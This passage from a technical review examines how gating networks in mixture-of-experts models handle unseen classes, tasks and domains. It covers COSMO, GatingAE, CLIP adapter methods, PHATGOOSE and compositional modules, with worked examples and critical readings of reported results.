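For "tiger" this gives 0.65 × 0.45 + 0.35 × 0.025 = 0.301, and for "okapi" 0.35 × 0.90 + 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.380. The model then multiplies by the gate weights as before. "Tiger" ends with 0.301 × 0.65, or about 0.196, and "okapi" with 0.380 × 0.35, or 0.133, so the answer is now right. (The working system takes the first product in each formula directly from the expert's own estimate, so its figures would differ a little.)

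Smoothing adds the same amount to all of an expert's classes, so it never changes which class that expert ranks first. It only changes the comparison between the two experts, mainly by applying the gate weight twice. In the example, the gate weights are 0.65 and 0.35, a ratio of 1.9 to 1, which becomes 3.4 to 1 when squared. Plain mixing would classify the tiger correctly only if p(seen) were above 0.667, whereas with smoothing, p(seen) only has to be above 0.60.

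The method therefore relies more on the gate. If the photograph had shown an okapi and the gate and both experts had given the same outputs, plain mixing would have been right and smoothing wrong. Whether smoothing helps overall depends on how often the gate favors the correct group of classes, which has to be tested.

### Results, and the quality of the gate

Atzmon and Chechik tested COSMO on AWA, on SUN (717 kinds of scene, such as types of room or landscape) and on CUB (200 species of bird). The table gives harmonic accuracy in per cent. The third row is for a simplified version with a hard gate that uses only an expert's highest probability.

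| Model | AWA | SUN | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAGO alone | 33.7 | 23.9 | 35.6 |
| LAGO with calibrated stacking | 54.5 | 31.9 | 47.9 |
| LAGO with a simple hard gate | 58.3 | 35.1 | 44.6 |
| COSMO | 63.6 | 41.0 | 50.2 |

On AWA, LAGO alone correctly classified 21.8% of unseen-class images and 73.6% of seen-class images. COSMO raised these to 52.8% and 80.0%. Much of the improvement over LAGO comes from correcting the bias in any way, since subtracting a constant achieves more than half of the gain on AWA and CUB. The benefits of COSMO's two refinements, the trained gate and smoothing, also overlap. The trained gate without smoothing scored 64.3, 39.7 and 49.1, and smoothing with the simple gate scored 63.6, 40.8 and 49.6. Either refinement alone came within about a point of the full model, and on AWA smoothing slightly lowered the trained gate's score.

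The gate still mistook many images from unseen classes for seen ones. On validation data, Atzmon and Chechik set the threshold so that 95% of seen-class images passed as seen. At that setting, 45.5% of the images from held-out classes also passed as seen on AWA, 77.5% on SUN and 72.0% on CUB. COSMO can use a stricter threshold, but the gate then rejects more seen-class images. On the CUB test set, COSMO classified 57.8% of seen-class images correctly, compared with 72.8% for the seen-class expert alone.

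Feeding the gate from both experts helped. One measure is how often the gate gives a random seen-class image a higher p(seen) than a random image from a held-out class, which would be 50% by chance. On SUN this was 77.7% with both experts' confidences as input and 61.0% with only the seen-class expert's. Two detectors of unfamiliar inputs from the same period, both more elaborate than the gate, did no better. Atzmon and Chechik suspect that this is because the seen and unseen classes are too alike. In CUB, for example, the black-throated blue warbler is a seen class and the cerulean warbler an unseen one, but they differ only in a few details of plumage, so neither registers as unfamiliar in a network that was not trained to tell them apart.

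### Why the parts cannot train together

In most mixtures of experts, the gate and the experts train together. Atzmon and Chechik explain why this fails when the gate separates seen from unseen classes. Joint training must either exclude the held-out classes from the seen-class expert's training or include them.

If the expert trains without the held-out classes, the gate has examples of unfamiliar images, but the expert never learns classes it must identify in the test. On CUB, this reduced accuracy on seen classes from 72.8% to 53%, and harmonic accuracy was 26.3%, compared with COSMO's 50.2%. If the expert trains on those classes too, every labelled image belongs to a seen class. A gate can then avoid all training errors by labelling every image "seen", which is in effect what the model learned to do. It classified 72.8% of seen-class images correctly, but only 0.1% of unseen-class images.

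Training the gate and the experts in turn avoids the dilemma because the held-out classes are unfamiliar while the gate trains and become ordinary seen classes when the experts retrain.

### Gates that measure distance to descriptions

COSMO's gate uses only confidence. *A Gating Model for Bias Calibration in Generalized Zero-shot Learning* (Kwon and AlRegib, 2022) presents a hard gate, GatingAE, that also uses class descriptions. Two small networks learn to place each seen-class image close to its class description in a shared space, and to reconstruct each from the other. For a new image, the model finds the nearest seen-class description and the nearest unseen-class description. If the unseen-class description is close enough relative to the seen-class one, the gate sends the image to the expert for unseen classes. Some newer mixtures go further and let the gate choose experts based on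 a description.

The simplest version of Kwon and AlRegib's GatingAE is equivalent to calibrated stacking. They argue that their gate is better because it never compares the biased seen-class scores with the unseen-class ones, but this is mistaken for that version. Let D be the distance to the nearest seen-class description and D′ the distance to the nearest unseen-class one. The gate picks the expert for unseen classes when exp(D)/exp(D′) exceeds a threshold, which happens exactly when D − D′ exceeds the threshold's logarithm. Each expert chooses the nearest description in its own set. This is the same as adding a constant to every seen-class distance and picking the nearest description overall, which is calibrated stacking. That constant alone raised harmonic accuracy from 37.2% to 64.0% on AWA and from 24.7% to 36.8% on SUN.

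The full version adds a second set of distances, measured between the image and the reconstructions, and a separately trained classifier for seen classes. It reached 65.6% on AWA, 41.4% on SUN and 56.4% on CUB, above COSMO on all three. Only the lead on CUB is large, and on that dataset COSMO used lists of attributes as descriptions, whereas GatingAE used features from ten written sentences per image.

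The gate's error rates follow the same pattern. When 95% of seen-class images passed, 15.6% of held-out-class images also passed on CUB, far below COSMO's 72.0%. The share was 76.2% on SUN, almost the same as COSMO's, and 55.0% on AWA, which was worse than COSMO's. The improvement on CUB seems more likely to come from richer descriptions than from a better gate design, although nobody tested COSMO with the same sentences.

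### Making up the missing examples

Classifiers may favor seen classes because only those classes have training examples, so another remedy is to create examples for the unseen ones. A generator network learns from the seen classes how descriptions relate to image features, then produces artificial features for the unseen classes from their descriptions. An ordinary classifier can train on the real and artificial features together.

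This leaves less for a gate to correct. When Atzmon and Chechik added COSMO to one such generative model instead of to LAGO, harmonic accuracy fell from 59.6% to 57.5% on AWA and slightly on SUN and CUB. It rose from 64.8% to 68.8% on a fourth data set, of flowers. They attribute the losses to a threshold that suited the validation classes better than the test classes.

*GZSL-MoE* (Alboody, Yacoub and colleagues, 2025) combines artificial features with a modern mixture of experts. It labels the points in laser scans of a workshop where people and robots work side by side. Walls, robots and people were seen classes, and the floor and a driverless vehicle were unseen. The generator and the final classifier both contain layers of experts with top-k routing, so the gates choose among interchangeable experts and do not decide whether a point belongs to a seen class.

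The researchers scored the result by overlap, which is the number of points that both the model and a human labeller assign to a class, divided by the number that either assigns to it. Average overlap on the unseen classes was 24.1%, against 12.2% for an earlier generative method without experts. On seen classes it was 52.2% against 48.3%. The researchers did not test the new model without its experts, so the gain may come from other differences, and they report trouble adapting the earlier method to their data. More experts did not help. A version with 32 experts, eight running at a time, labelled 56.7% of unseen-class points correctly, compared with 65.0% for a version with eight experts, two running at a time. The test covered only two unseen classes in a single workshop, so the results are weak evidence for any general claim.

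### Returning unfamiliar images to the original model

Most of this work predates the wide use of vision-language models, which give a gate a new fallback. The best known is OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from web images and their accompanying text to represent both in one space. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with texts such as "a photo of an okapi" and picks the closest. It needs no labelled examples of okapis beyond whatever the web supplied, and users can add a class by typing its name.

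CLIP loses some of this breadth when developers train it further on a narrow task. In a standard test, researchers train it on eleven data sets in turn, including aircraft, satellite images, flowers and handwritten digits, and measure its accuracy on those it has not reached yet. *Boosting Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models via Mixture-of-Experts Adapters* (Yu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 69.4% for the original CLIP and 44.6% after ordinary further training.

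Their method does not change CLIP's weights and adds 22 small experts, called adapters, at each layer. Each data set gets its own gate, which picks two of the 22. After training on a data set, the method freezes the experts used most by that data set's gate, so later training cannot overwrite them.

A separate selector decides which gate to use, if any. For each data set, it has a small network trained to compress and reconstruct the features of that data set's images, so the reconstruction error tends to be higher for unfamiliar images. If all the errors for a new image are above a threshold, the image goes to the original CLIP. Otherwise it goes to the gate for the data set with the lowest error. The selector is an outlier detector much like that of Socher and colleagues, but the model it falls back on can already classify many unfamiliar images well. A gate inside a language model usually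 has no such fallback and has to pick its k experts however uncertain the choice is.

With the selector, accuracy was 68.9% on data sets the model had not yet trained on. After all eleven data sets, it averaged 85.0%, compared with 65.3% for the original CLIP. Adding experts was not enough to preserve CLIP's accuracy on new data sets, which fell to 44.1% with 22 experts and a single gate, no better than with ordinary further training. Yu and colleagues credit the separate gates for the difference. The return to the original model probably matters at least as much, because 68.9% is almost the same as the 69.4% CLIP achieves by itself. Sending every unfamiliar image back to CLIP could not raise accuracy above that 69.4%.

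Later systems therefore blend the two models. In *Separation and Collaboration*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2025) noticed that training on earlier data sets could improve accuracy on a later one. Their system uses a multimodal language model, which takes pictures as well as text, to check whether an image fits the description of any data set learned so far. If it fits none, the system adds the outputs of CLIP and the adapters, giving the adapters more weight as training goes on. Accuracy on data sets it had not yet been trained on was 69.8%, slightly above CLIP alone.

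*CREST* (Mandalika, Schild and colleagues, 2026) replaced the all-or-nothing return with a gradual one. Its model has one large adapter shared by all data sets and a small extra one for each. A number α between 0 and 1 multiplies everything the adapters add to CLIP's processing of the image. This number falls as the image fits the best-matching data set worse, compared with that data set's own training images. It is 0.998 for an image with a typical fit, 0.5 when the misfit is two standard deviations above average, and 0.002 at four, which leaves CLIP's image network practically unaltered.

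Fixing α at 1 cut accuracy on data sets not yet reached from 72.8% to 69.1%, but barely changed accuracy on those already learned (89.4% against 89.5%). The gradual return to CLIP therefore helped on data sets not yet reached, as intended. It cannot fully explain why the system beats the original CLIP, since returning to CLIP can only reproduce CLIP's results. The text adapter, which stays active even when α is near zero, may account for the rest of the improvement.

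*CLIP-FMoE* (2026) reports a similar benefit in a different setting, where CLIP is trained further on long image captions. This training alone lowered CLIP's average zero-shot classification accuracy by nearly 4%. With experts and a gate that fuses their output with CLIP's pretrained knowledge, the drop was under 1%, and the model kept its improvement in matching images to captions.

### When the data set is a secret too

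The 85.0% figure for Yu and colleagues' system comes from a test in which the model is told which data set each image comes from, so it chooses only among that set's classes. Tests of zero-shot learning before 2016 gave models the same help, which made the task look easy. Mandalika and colleagues reprint results for a harder version, in which the model chooses among the classes of all the data sets learned so far. In that version, Yu and colleagues' system averaged 66.9% after the last data set, and its score on satellite images fell from 95.7% to 0.0%.

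Mandalika and colleagues blame the choice of adapter, and say that an image sent to the wrong one is nearly impossible to classify correctly. Their own experiments suggest that the harm from a wrong choice depends on the model's design. When they gave CREST a cruder gate that identified the right data set for only 64.2% of images, the model still classified 84.8% correctly. If both averages weight the data sets alike, at least a fifth of the images must have gone to the wrong adapter and received the right label. With their best gate, which was right 95.4% of the time, accuracy rose to 89.5%. Most of CREST's adapter is common to all data sets, so a wrong choice affects only the small remainder. In GatingAE, by contrast, an okapi that the hard gate sends to the expert for seen classes will be misclassified, because "okapi" is not among the labels that expert can assign.

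### Whether "unseen" still means unseen

Yu and colleagues and their successors call a data set unseen if they have not yet trained the adapters on it. CLIP may already have been trained on many examples of its classes. A web photograph captioned "okapi at the zoo" is effectively a labelled example, so okapis are probably a seen class for CLIP by the definition that Chao or Atzmon and Chechik used. None of the adapter studies checked how much the test classes, or even the test images, overlap with CLIP's original training data.

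CLIP's accuracy before any further training fits this suspicion. It scores 89.0% on cat and dog breeds and 88.5% on dishes of food, both common subjects of captioned photographs, but 24.3% on aircraft models and 54.9% on satellite images. The low aircraft score could also be because aircraft models are hard to tell apart. In the older experiments, Chao and colleagues took their image features from a network trained on a thousand labelled ImageNet classes, which may also have included animals that counted as unseen in their tests.

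The word "unseen" now covers at least two situations that need different tests. In one, a particular adapter has not learned the class but the underlying model has. The gate then has to choose between two competent models, and researchers can check its choices directly by running both models on labelled images and seeing which is right more often. The studies of CLIP adapters give fairly good evidence that a gate can make this choice well.

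The other is a class that no part of the system has been trained on in any form, as the okapi was supposed to be. No model trained on the class is available to fall back on, so the system must recombine familiar parts according to a description. High accuracy from CLIP on an "unseen" data set is weak evidence of that ability, because memory of similar captioned pictures would produce the same score. A stricter test would use things that did not exist when OpenAI gathered CLIP's training data, such as newly released gadgets and car models, which Socher and colleagues gave as examples in 2013.

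## Recombining experts for new classes and new tasks

When no part of a system has been trained on a class, the gate has to combine experts that learned other things. It can choose them based on the image, the description of the class, or both.

A gate that receives only the image produces one set of weights per image, whichever class the model is checking for. The model uses the class description later, when it compares the experts' output with each class. A gate that receives the class description can combine the experts one way for "okapi" and another way for "horse", even without training images of okapis. This takes more computation, because the experts have to process the image again for each class.

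### Building a classifier for "wet dog"

Purushwalkam, Nickel and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Driven Modular Networks for Zero-Shot Compositional Learning*, built a gate that receives a description but no image. Each label pairs an attribute with an object. The training photographs might show cute dogs, cute cats and wet cats, while the test includes a wet dog, an unseen combination of known parts.

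A pretrained image network, which stays frozen, first turns the photograph into a vector. The vector then passes through layers of small networks called modules, which are the experts of this model. Each layer has 24 modules, and each module takes in and puts out 16 numbers. Every module receives a weighted sum of the outputs of the n modules in the layer below:

xⱼ = g₁ⱼ·o₁ + g₂ⱼ·o₂ + … + gₙⱼ·oₙ

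Here xⱼ is the input of module j, oₖ is the output of module k in the layer below, and gₖⱼ is the gate weight on the connection between them. The gate is a small network that uses one learned vector for "wet" and one for "dog" to compute a score for every connection. A softmax over the connections into each module turns the scores into weights. The last layer produces a single number measuring how well the photograph fits the pair. The model repeats this for every candidate pair and picks the pair with the highest number.

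Suppose two modules feed a third. For "wet cat", the gate gives the two connections scores of 2 and 0, so their weights are 0.881 and 0.119. For "cute dog", the scores are 0 and 1, and the weights are 0.269 and 0.731. The pair "wet dog" never occurred in training, but the gate has learned a vector for each word and might combine the two vectors into scores of 1 and 0.5, with weights of 0.622 and 0.378. Only these weights are new, and the modules stay as they were after training on other pairs.

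The researchers used two data sets. MIT-States has photographs of 245 objects with 115 attributes, such as "mossy" or "diced", and UT-Zappos has 12 types of shoe with 16 attributes, mostly materials. Half the pairs in each test set were unseen. Like Chao and colleagues, the researchers measured the area under the curve of unseen against seen accuracy. The area was 0.029 on MIT-States, compared with 0.024 for the best earlier method, and 0.293 on UT-Zappos, compared with 0.271. The best harmonic accuracy rose from 11.6% to 13.0% on MIT-States and from 41.0% to 45.0% on UT-Zappos.

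The MIT-States figures are low partly because a photograph of a wet dog may also show a small or young dog, and only one label counts as correct. With three guesses per photograph, the area was 0.115. The gain lies more in the balance between seen and unseen pairs than in recognising unseen pairs. With the settings that most favoured unseen pairs, the modular network named 20.1% of them correctly on MIT-States, the same as one earlier method, and 60.0% on UT-Zappos, where another earlier method reached 62.3%.

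To measure what the gate contributed, Purushwalkam and colleagues trained the same network with the same connection weights for all pairs and supplied the pair as an extra input beside the image. On validation data, the area fell from 0.035 to 0.032 on MIT-States and from 0.368 to 0.327 on UT-Zappos, still above every earlier method in the comparison. When they supplied the pair only after the modules had processed the image, the area fell to 0.008 and 0.201. Most of the benefit therefore comes from processing the image and the pair together. Using the pair to set gate weights works somewhat better than adding it to the input.

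The argument that mixtures should handle new inputs assumes that particular experts match reusable parts. This is only loosely true of this network, because the gate weights mainly followed appearance. "Coiled steel" and "molten steel" received very different weights, as did "rusty water" and "rusty wire". One module had its largest weights for dark fire, dark oceans and dark clouds, so it followed an attribute across objects. Another had its largest weights for large, small and mossy trees.

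### Patch experts and attribute lists

Image-only gates can work well for unseen classes, even though the description enters only at the end. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) obtained good results with them in *Fine-Grained Zero-Shot Learning with Attribute-Centric Representations*, using far more detailed descriptions than a pair of words. Each bird species in CUB, for instance, has a list of 312 attributes.

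The model, ACR, is a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into small square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. An extra token summarises the whole image. In each layer, a set of experts adds a correction to each patch's vector. Each expert is a low-rank adapter, a small network that compresses the vector to a few numbers and expands it again.

Two gates choose the experts together. One computes scores u from the summary token, and the other computes scores vₘ from patch m. The model blends them:

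gₘ = (1 − α)·u + α·vₘ

It keeps the k highest values of gₘ and applies softmax to those. Suppose three experts have scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the whole image and 0, 1 and 4 for a patch on the bird's throat, and α is 0.5. The blended scores are 1, 1 and 2, so the throat patch goes first to the third expert, although the first expert has the highest score for the whole image.

After the last layer, the model scores every patch for every attribute, such as "white throat". For each attribute, another gate keeps only one patch. The researchers call this stage a mixture of attribute experts, but the term is loose, since each "expert" is one attribute's set of coefficients and the gate chooses a patch for it. The stage gives a predicted strength for each attribute. To score a class, the model multiplies each strength by the matching value in the class's attribute list and adds the products. Recognising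 a new class requires only its list, and the experts process each image once.

The table gives accuracy in per cent when the model chooses among all classes. AwA2 is a newer collection of photographs of the 50 animals in AWA.

| Data set | Unseen classes | Seen classes | Harmonic accuracy | Best earlier model (harmonic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 72.8 | 82.2 | 77.2 | 75.7 |
| AwA2 | 74.1 | 86.3 | 79.7 | 77.6 |
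| SUN | 60.0 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 53.8 |

These figures are well above those of COSMO and GatingAE, but much of the difference comes from the image network. A plain vision transformer with an attribute layer and no experts reached 63.8% on CUB and 67.8% on AwA2. The next table shows how ACR performed with parts removed, in both the older zero-shot test and the generalised one.

| Version | CUB zero-shot | CUB harmonic | AwA2 zero-shot | AwA2 harmonic |
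|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ACR | 80.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 | 79.7 |
| Without the patch gate | 76.9 | 74.1 | 72.4 | 75.9 |
| Without consistency between layers | 78.8 | 74.6 | 71.5 | 73.3 |
| Without load balancing | 77.7 | 76.3 | 75.7 | 78.2 |
| Plain transformer | 76.8 | 63.8 | 61.4 | 67.8 |

The consistency term penalises sending a patch to different experts in successive layers. On AwA2, removing either this term or the patch gate raised accuracy on seen classes by about three points but lowered it on unseen classes, from 74.1% to 62.0% and 66.0% respectively. Zero-shot accuracy, where only unseen classes are options, also fell, so a stronger bias towards seen classes cannot fully explain the drop. Stable routing of patches thus seems to matter mainly for transferring knowledge to new animals.

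Without the patch gate, the model kept about three quarters of its lead in harmonic accuracy over the plain transformer on CUB, and two thirds on AwA2. Chen, Guo and colleagues did not compare the experts with a single ordinary adapter of the same total size, so specialisation may explain little of the remaining lead.

The researchers did not assign attributes to the experts. To see what each expert had learned, they collected the patches for which its gate weights were highest. For some experts, these patches showed mostly mottled plumage. For others, they showed areas of solid colour, edges of beaks and feathers, or backgrounds of leaves and sky. Such features can recur in a species that is new to the model, as the argument for recombination requires. However, the patches with the highest weights do not show what else an expert processes.

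### Gates for experts that already exist

For new tasks, developers can often start from experts that other people have trained. By 2024, users of the model-sharing site Hugging Face had uploaded more than 17,000 adapters, many of them low-rank adapters for language models, each trained for a task such as summarising or answering questions. Users usually share an adapter without its training data, so nobody can train a single gate on all the data.

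Chen, Chua and Maul (2020) made an early attempt at this problem in *Towards a Universal Gating Network for Mixtures of Experts*. They ran each image through every expert and used one pretrained gate to predict whether the image belonged to each one. The gate received only the mean, maximum and standard deviation of an expert's class scores, so it could work with experts that had any number of classes. After training with experts on handwritten digits, the gate assigned images of clothing and Japanese characters to the correct one of two new experts 87.6% of the time.

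The gate did not always transfer so well. Researchers trained one version on a digit expert and a CIFAR-10 expert, then tested it on two experts that each classified five of the ten digits. The combined system classified 81.6% of the digits correctly, compared with 92.9% when the researchers used no gate and took the highest class score from either expert.

Muqeeth, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Route Among Specialized Experts for Zero-Shot Generalization*, instead had each contributor train a small gate for their own expert. Their method, PHATGOOSE, begins with a finished low-rank adapter, which adds B·A·u to the output W·u of a layer in the original model. Here u is the hidden state, and A and B are the adapter's two narrow matrices. The contributor freezes everything and adds a gate vector v:

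output = W·u + B·A·u·σ(v·u)

The function σ turns the score v·u into a number between 0 and 1, which scales the adapter's contribution. This step trains only v, for 100 rounds, on the adapter's own data. The researchers expect v to become similar to the hidden states typical of the adapter's task.

A library then collects the gate vectors of all its experts. At each layer, the model rescales these vectors and the token's hidden state to a common mean and spread, compares each vector with the hidden state, and runs the two experts whose vectors match it best. A token may therefore use an adapter for summarising in one layer and one for answering questions in the next. Each gate trains without the other experts, so the gates never compete during training, unlike those of Jacobs and colleagues.

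PHATGOOSE's gate has no separate input for a task description and does not need one, because the user's prompt normally states the task and the hidden states carry that information to the gate. Changing the question therefore changes the gate's input.

The researchers tested a language model with 3 billion parameters and either 36 or 166 experts on tasks for which it had no expert. The table gives average scores. "Multitask" is a single model trained on the combined data of all 36 experts. The last row shows the scores of the best expert for each test set. It is for comparison only, because choosing that expert requires already knowing the test scores.

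| Method | Held-out tasks, 36 experts | BIG-bench Hard, 36 | BIG-bench Lite, 36 | BIG-bench Hard, 166 | BIG-bench Lite, 166 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHATGOOSE | 56.9 | 34.9 | 37.3 | 35.6 | 35.2 |
| Multitask | 51.6 | 34.9 | 36.6 | – | – |
| Average of all experts | 45.4 | 35.3 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 34.0 |
| Expert with the most similar training example | 50.0 | 30.9 | 33.6 | 31.4 | 33.1 |
| Best expert per test set | 57.2 | 42.2 | 43.5 | 45.5 | 46.5 |

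PHATGOOSE beat multitask training by 5.3 points on the held-out tasks, even though its experts were trained separately. Most of that lead came from three of the eleven data sets, and some of the held-out tasks were similar to training tasks. On Story Cloze, where the model picks the right ending for a story, a single expert trained on other data scored 94.2%, and PHATGOOSE scored 96.3%. On the more varied BIG-bench tasks, PHATGOOSE did about as well as multitask training and hardly better than averaging all the experts without a gate.

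The best evidence that PHATGOOSE recombines experts comes from CB, a small test of whether one statement follows from another. PHATGOOSE almost never used the expert that did best on this test, but it used a wide range of others and beat that expert by more than ten points. Across all the test sets, scores were almost unrelated to how closely the gate's choices matched the best single expert.

Increasing the library from 36 to 166 experts helped slightly on BIG-bench Hard and hurt on BIG-bench Lite. Muqeeth and colleagues found that scores tended to rise on tasks that need reasoning and fall on those that need particular knowledge, perhaps because the gate is less able to select the one expert that memorised the relevant facts. In a smaller model, training each gate together with its expert, rather than after it, lowered the average score on held-out tasks by 5.6 points. The researchers suspect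 that an expert trained with its gate learns to offset the gate's scaling, which leaves the gate less informative.

### What newer expert libraries add

Work in 2025 and 2026 mostly avoids training a gate at all. It relies on examples, written descriptions or the experts' own weights.

*Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) presents LORAUTER, a system that matches a prompt to known tasks before choosing experts, which here are LoRA adapters. It keeps a small set of labelled examples for each task and tests in advance which adapter does best on them. For a new prompt, it finds the tasks with the most similar examples and adds the outputs of their adapters, giving more weight to closer matches. With 48 adapters, it scored 5.2 points higher on unseen tasks than the strongest rival method. When the library had an adapter for the task,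 it reached 101.2% of that adapter's performance. It remained competitive when choosing from more than 1,500 public adapters, which suggests that labelled examples help to filter out poor ones.

*JevSoup* (2026) gives every expert a card that describes its abilities in ordinary language and combines the relevant experts for each input. The "wet dog" model uses descriptions of classes instead. With a card, a developer can add an expert without labelled examples, but the choice of experts then depends on how accurate the cards are.

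A whole expert may be too large a unit for the gate to select. A low-rank adapter is a sum of simpler pieces, and *HiLoRA* (2025) examined the pieces of five adapters for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Pieces from different adapters formed clusters, and the best choice of pieces for an unseen task appeared to use only some of the clusters. Running a whole adapter would bring in unrelated pieces that interfere, so the method lets the gate select individual pieces, without further training.

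Most of these gates always select at least one expert. *Towards Continual Motion-Language Agents* (2026), which deals with models that describe and generate human movement, uses a gate that can select none. Like the selector of Yu and colleagues, this gate uses reconstruction errors to recognise inputs that fit none of the experts, but it does not supply a suitable expert for them.

### How many experts a combination needs

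Even with a good gate, a model that runs too few experts may leave out one it needs. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts for Compositional Generalization*, tested this with artificial puzzles. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid whose cells each contain M numbers, and each number follows one of eight rules across the grid. The model sees eight cells and must predict every number in the ninth. The researchers kept a quarter of the possible rule combinations out of training and tested the model on them.

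The researchers trained transformers with eight experts per layer and varied how many ran on each token. On new combinations, running one expert gave the worst accuracy at every level of difficulty. Running two worked about as well as running more on easy puzzles, but worse on hard ones. From M = 4 upwards, the best number of experts roughly matched the number of rules. They suggest that experts may specialise in particular rules, but the result alone does not establish that, since running more experts also gives the model more computation per token.

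They also changed the number of active experts in two already trained language models. In the test, Skill-Mix, a model writes a short text that combines several language skills, and GPT-4 grades it. Mixtral, which normally uses two of its eight experts, earned full marks on every test with one or two skills and on none with four. With four or five experts active, it earned full marks on 20% of the four-skill tests, but its score on one-skill tests fell from 100% to 20%.

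This is weak evidence. The reported standard errors fit a sample of only five cases, so 20% would mean one success. The rows for three and eight experts are identical in every figure, which looks like a copying error. The second model, DBRX, gave similarly erratic results. The puzzle experiments are more convincing because those models were tested with the same number of experts they used in training. Running extra experts in Mixtral, by contrast, gives its later layers sums of expert outputs unlike those in training.

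Zhao and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. Leaving out constants, they model the total error as

error = N²/k + √(N·k·d·log(T/k)/m)

where N is the number of skills in the data, k the number of active experts, T the number of experts, d the complexity of the gate and m the number of training examples. The first term falls as more experts share the N² possible pairs of skills. The second represents the difficulty of learning from limited data which experts to combine. The researchers conclude that the best k lies between one or two experts and all of them, and that it rises with N.

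Their formula does not support this conclusion as written. When every expert runs, k equals T, so the logarithm is zero and the second term vanishes. The first term is also at its lowest there, so the formula always favours running all the experts. The bound that they prove contains log T in place of log(T/k), and it does produce a trade-off. Keeping only the part that grows with k, the best number of experts is proportional to

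N·(m / (d·log T))^(1/3)

up to the limit of T. Twice as many skills then call for twice as many experts, as does eight times as much data. But the match with the puzzles is looser than it looks. N counts all the skills in the data, and the theory assumes that each input combines exactly two. In the experiments, the total number of rules stayed at eight, and the number in each puzzle changed. The first term is also an assumption about how experts divide the work, which the researchers did not derive from training.

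### Two experts that each know half the answer

A new combination can fail even when the library has an expert for each part. In *Position*, Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained one adapter on facts about who is married to whom and another on where people live. The facts were deliberately false, so the original model could not have learned them already. They then asked where a person's spouse lives, which requires one fact from each adapter.

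Six language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters answered between 1% and 9% of these questions correctly when using Arrow, a gate that chooses between adapters based on the adapters' own weights. Asking the models to reason step by step did not solve the problem. The researchers proved that, in a simplified one-layer transformer, adding two such adapters cannot give the right answer. Each adapter changes the output for one type of prompt. A question that combines both relations partly resembles both types, so the model produces a blend of the two adapters' answers. To answer correctly, it would have to find the spouse and then look up where that person lives.

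Accuracy on the original questions rose to between 74% and 95% when both adapters also trained on worked examples of the combined question, with the reasoning written out and with invented people and places. The facts needed for the test were still split between the adapters, so the system did combine knowledge that neither adapter had alone. It had previously lacked the procedure for doing so. With the same examples but no written reasoning, accuracy was at most 12%, and with worked examples in only one adapter it was at most 35%. Examples that used partly different relations, such as where someone studied, still raised accuracy to between 43% and 92%.

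In a test on school mathematics, adapters trained on easier problems made a specialised model worse at harder ones. Its accuracy fell from 68% to 34% when the researchers averaged the adapters, and to 27% when they used Arrow. They suspect that the adapters, which were trained on solutions in plain language, suppressed the model's tendency to calculate with code.

Chen, Hoang and colleagues conclude that combining adapters is ineffective for new tasks unless the training data already represent those tasks. This conclusion is too strong to apply to all gates, because they did not test trained gates such as PHATGOOSE's. But their experiments add a condition to the argument for recombination. Besides having the parts and choosing the right experts, the model must be able to combine the parts, and it may need examples to learn how.

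### An attribute that no expert has learned

Recombination stops working well when a needed part is missing. Suppose none of the forty training animals has scales, and the unseen classes are the pangolin and the giant anteater. Both descriptions list a long tail and a long tongue, and the only difference is that the pangolin's also lists scales.

ACR scores a class by multiplying each predicted attribute strength by that attribute's value in the class's list and adding the results. If "scales" has the value 0 for every training animal, its predicted strength doesn't affect any score during training. The training error therefore doesn't depend on the coefficients for scales, so they remain arbitrary.

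Suppose the input is a pangolin and the model outputs 0.9 for a long tail, 0.8 for a long tongue and an arbitrary −0.3 for scales. The anteater scores 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 and the pangolin 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4, so the model predicts "anteater". With +0.3 for scales, it would have been right by luck. Better routing cannot fix this, because the two scores always differ by the untrained number. If the lists also differed in a familiar attribute, such as coat colour, the model could tell the animals apart without detecting scales.

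A gate that receives the description might also handle an attribute that is absent from training. The "wet dog" model has no learned vector for such an attribute, but Purushwalkam and colleagues point out that word vectors could replace the learned ones. The word vector for "scaly" may be close to those for "rough" or "cracked", so the gate would connect the modules much as it does for those words. This could work to the extent that scales look like other rough surfaces, but the researchers did not test it.

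In either design, the pretrained image network may already distinguish scales from fur, because its ImageNet training could have included scaly animals. Ruling this out would require removing every scaly animal from that training as well, then checking whether the model can separate pangolins from anteaters.

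## Known classes in unseen domains

A model trained on photographs can recognize a tiger in a pencil sketch only if it relies on features that both domains share and its gate sends the sketch to experts that use those features.

Researchers usually test whether a model recognizes known classes in unseen domains by holding out one domain at a time. PACS, for example, has 9,991 images of seven classes in four domains: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train a model on three domains and test it on the fourth. They repeat this with each domain held out and average the four accuracies. DomainBed, a standard benchmark, applies the same procedure to several image datasets.

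### Which rule a network learns

A network trained on photographs can learn to identify elephants by their thick grey skin or by their large ears, tusks and trunk. Both rules may fit the training photographs equally well, but only the second also works on drawings, where the skin may be any colour. Li, Shen and colleagues (2022) argued in *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Are Domain Generalizable Learners* that a network's architecture influences which rule it learns.

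Their argument uses a measure called alignment. Suppose a network has n modules, N₁ to Nₙ, and a rule splits into n steps, f₁ to fₙ, one for each module. Then

alignment value = n · maxᵢ M(fᵢ, Nᵢ, ε, δ)

Here M is the number of training examples that module Nᵢ needs to learn step fᵢ to within error ε, with a failure probability of at most δ. If three modules need 100, 200 and 500 examples, the value is 3 × 500 = 1,500. A lower value means the architecture suits the rule better.

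The first theorem compares this value with the number of training examples, T. Let A(c) be the alignment value for a rule that holds in both the training and test domains, and A(s) the value for one that holds only in training:

If A(c) ≤ T, then P(test error ≤ O(ε)) > 1 − O(δ).

If A(s) ≤ T, then P(test error > ω(ε)) > 1 − O(δ).

The theorem implies that a network will probably do well on drawings if it has enough data to learn the ears-and-trunk rule, and badly if it has enough to learn the grey-skin rule. If it had enough data for both, the theorem would predict both success and failure. Li and colleagues avoid this contradiction by making ε so small that only one condition holds. Their proof also assumes that the modules train one after another and receive the correct intermediate answers, which they concede is impractical.

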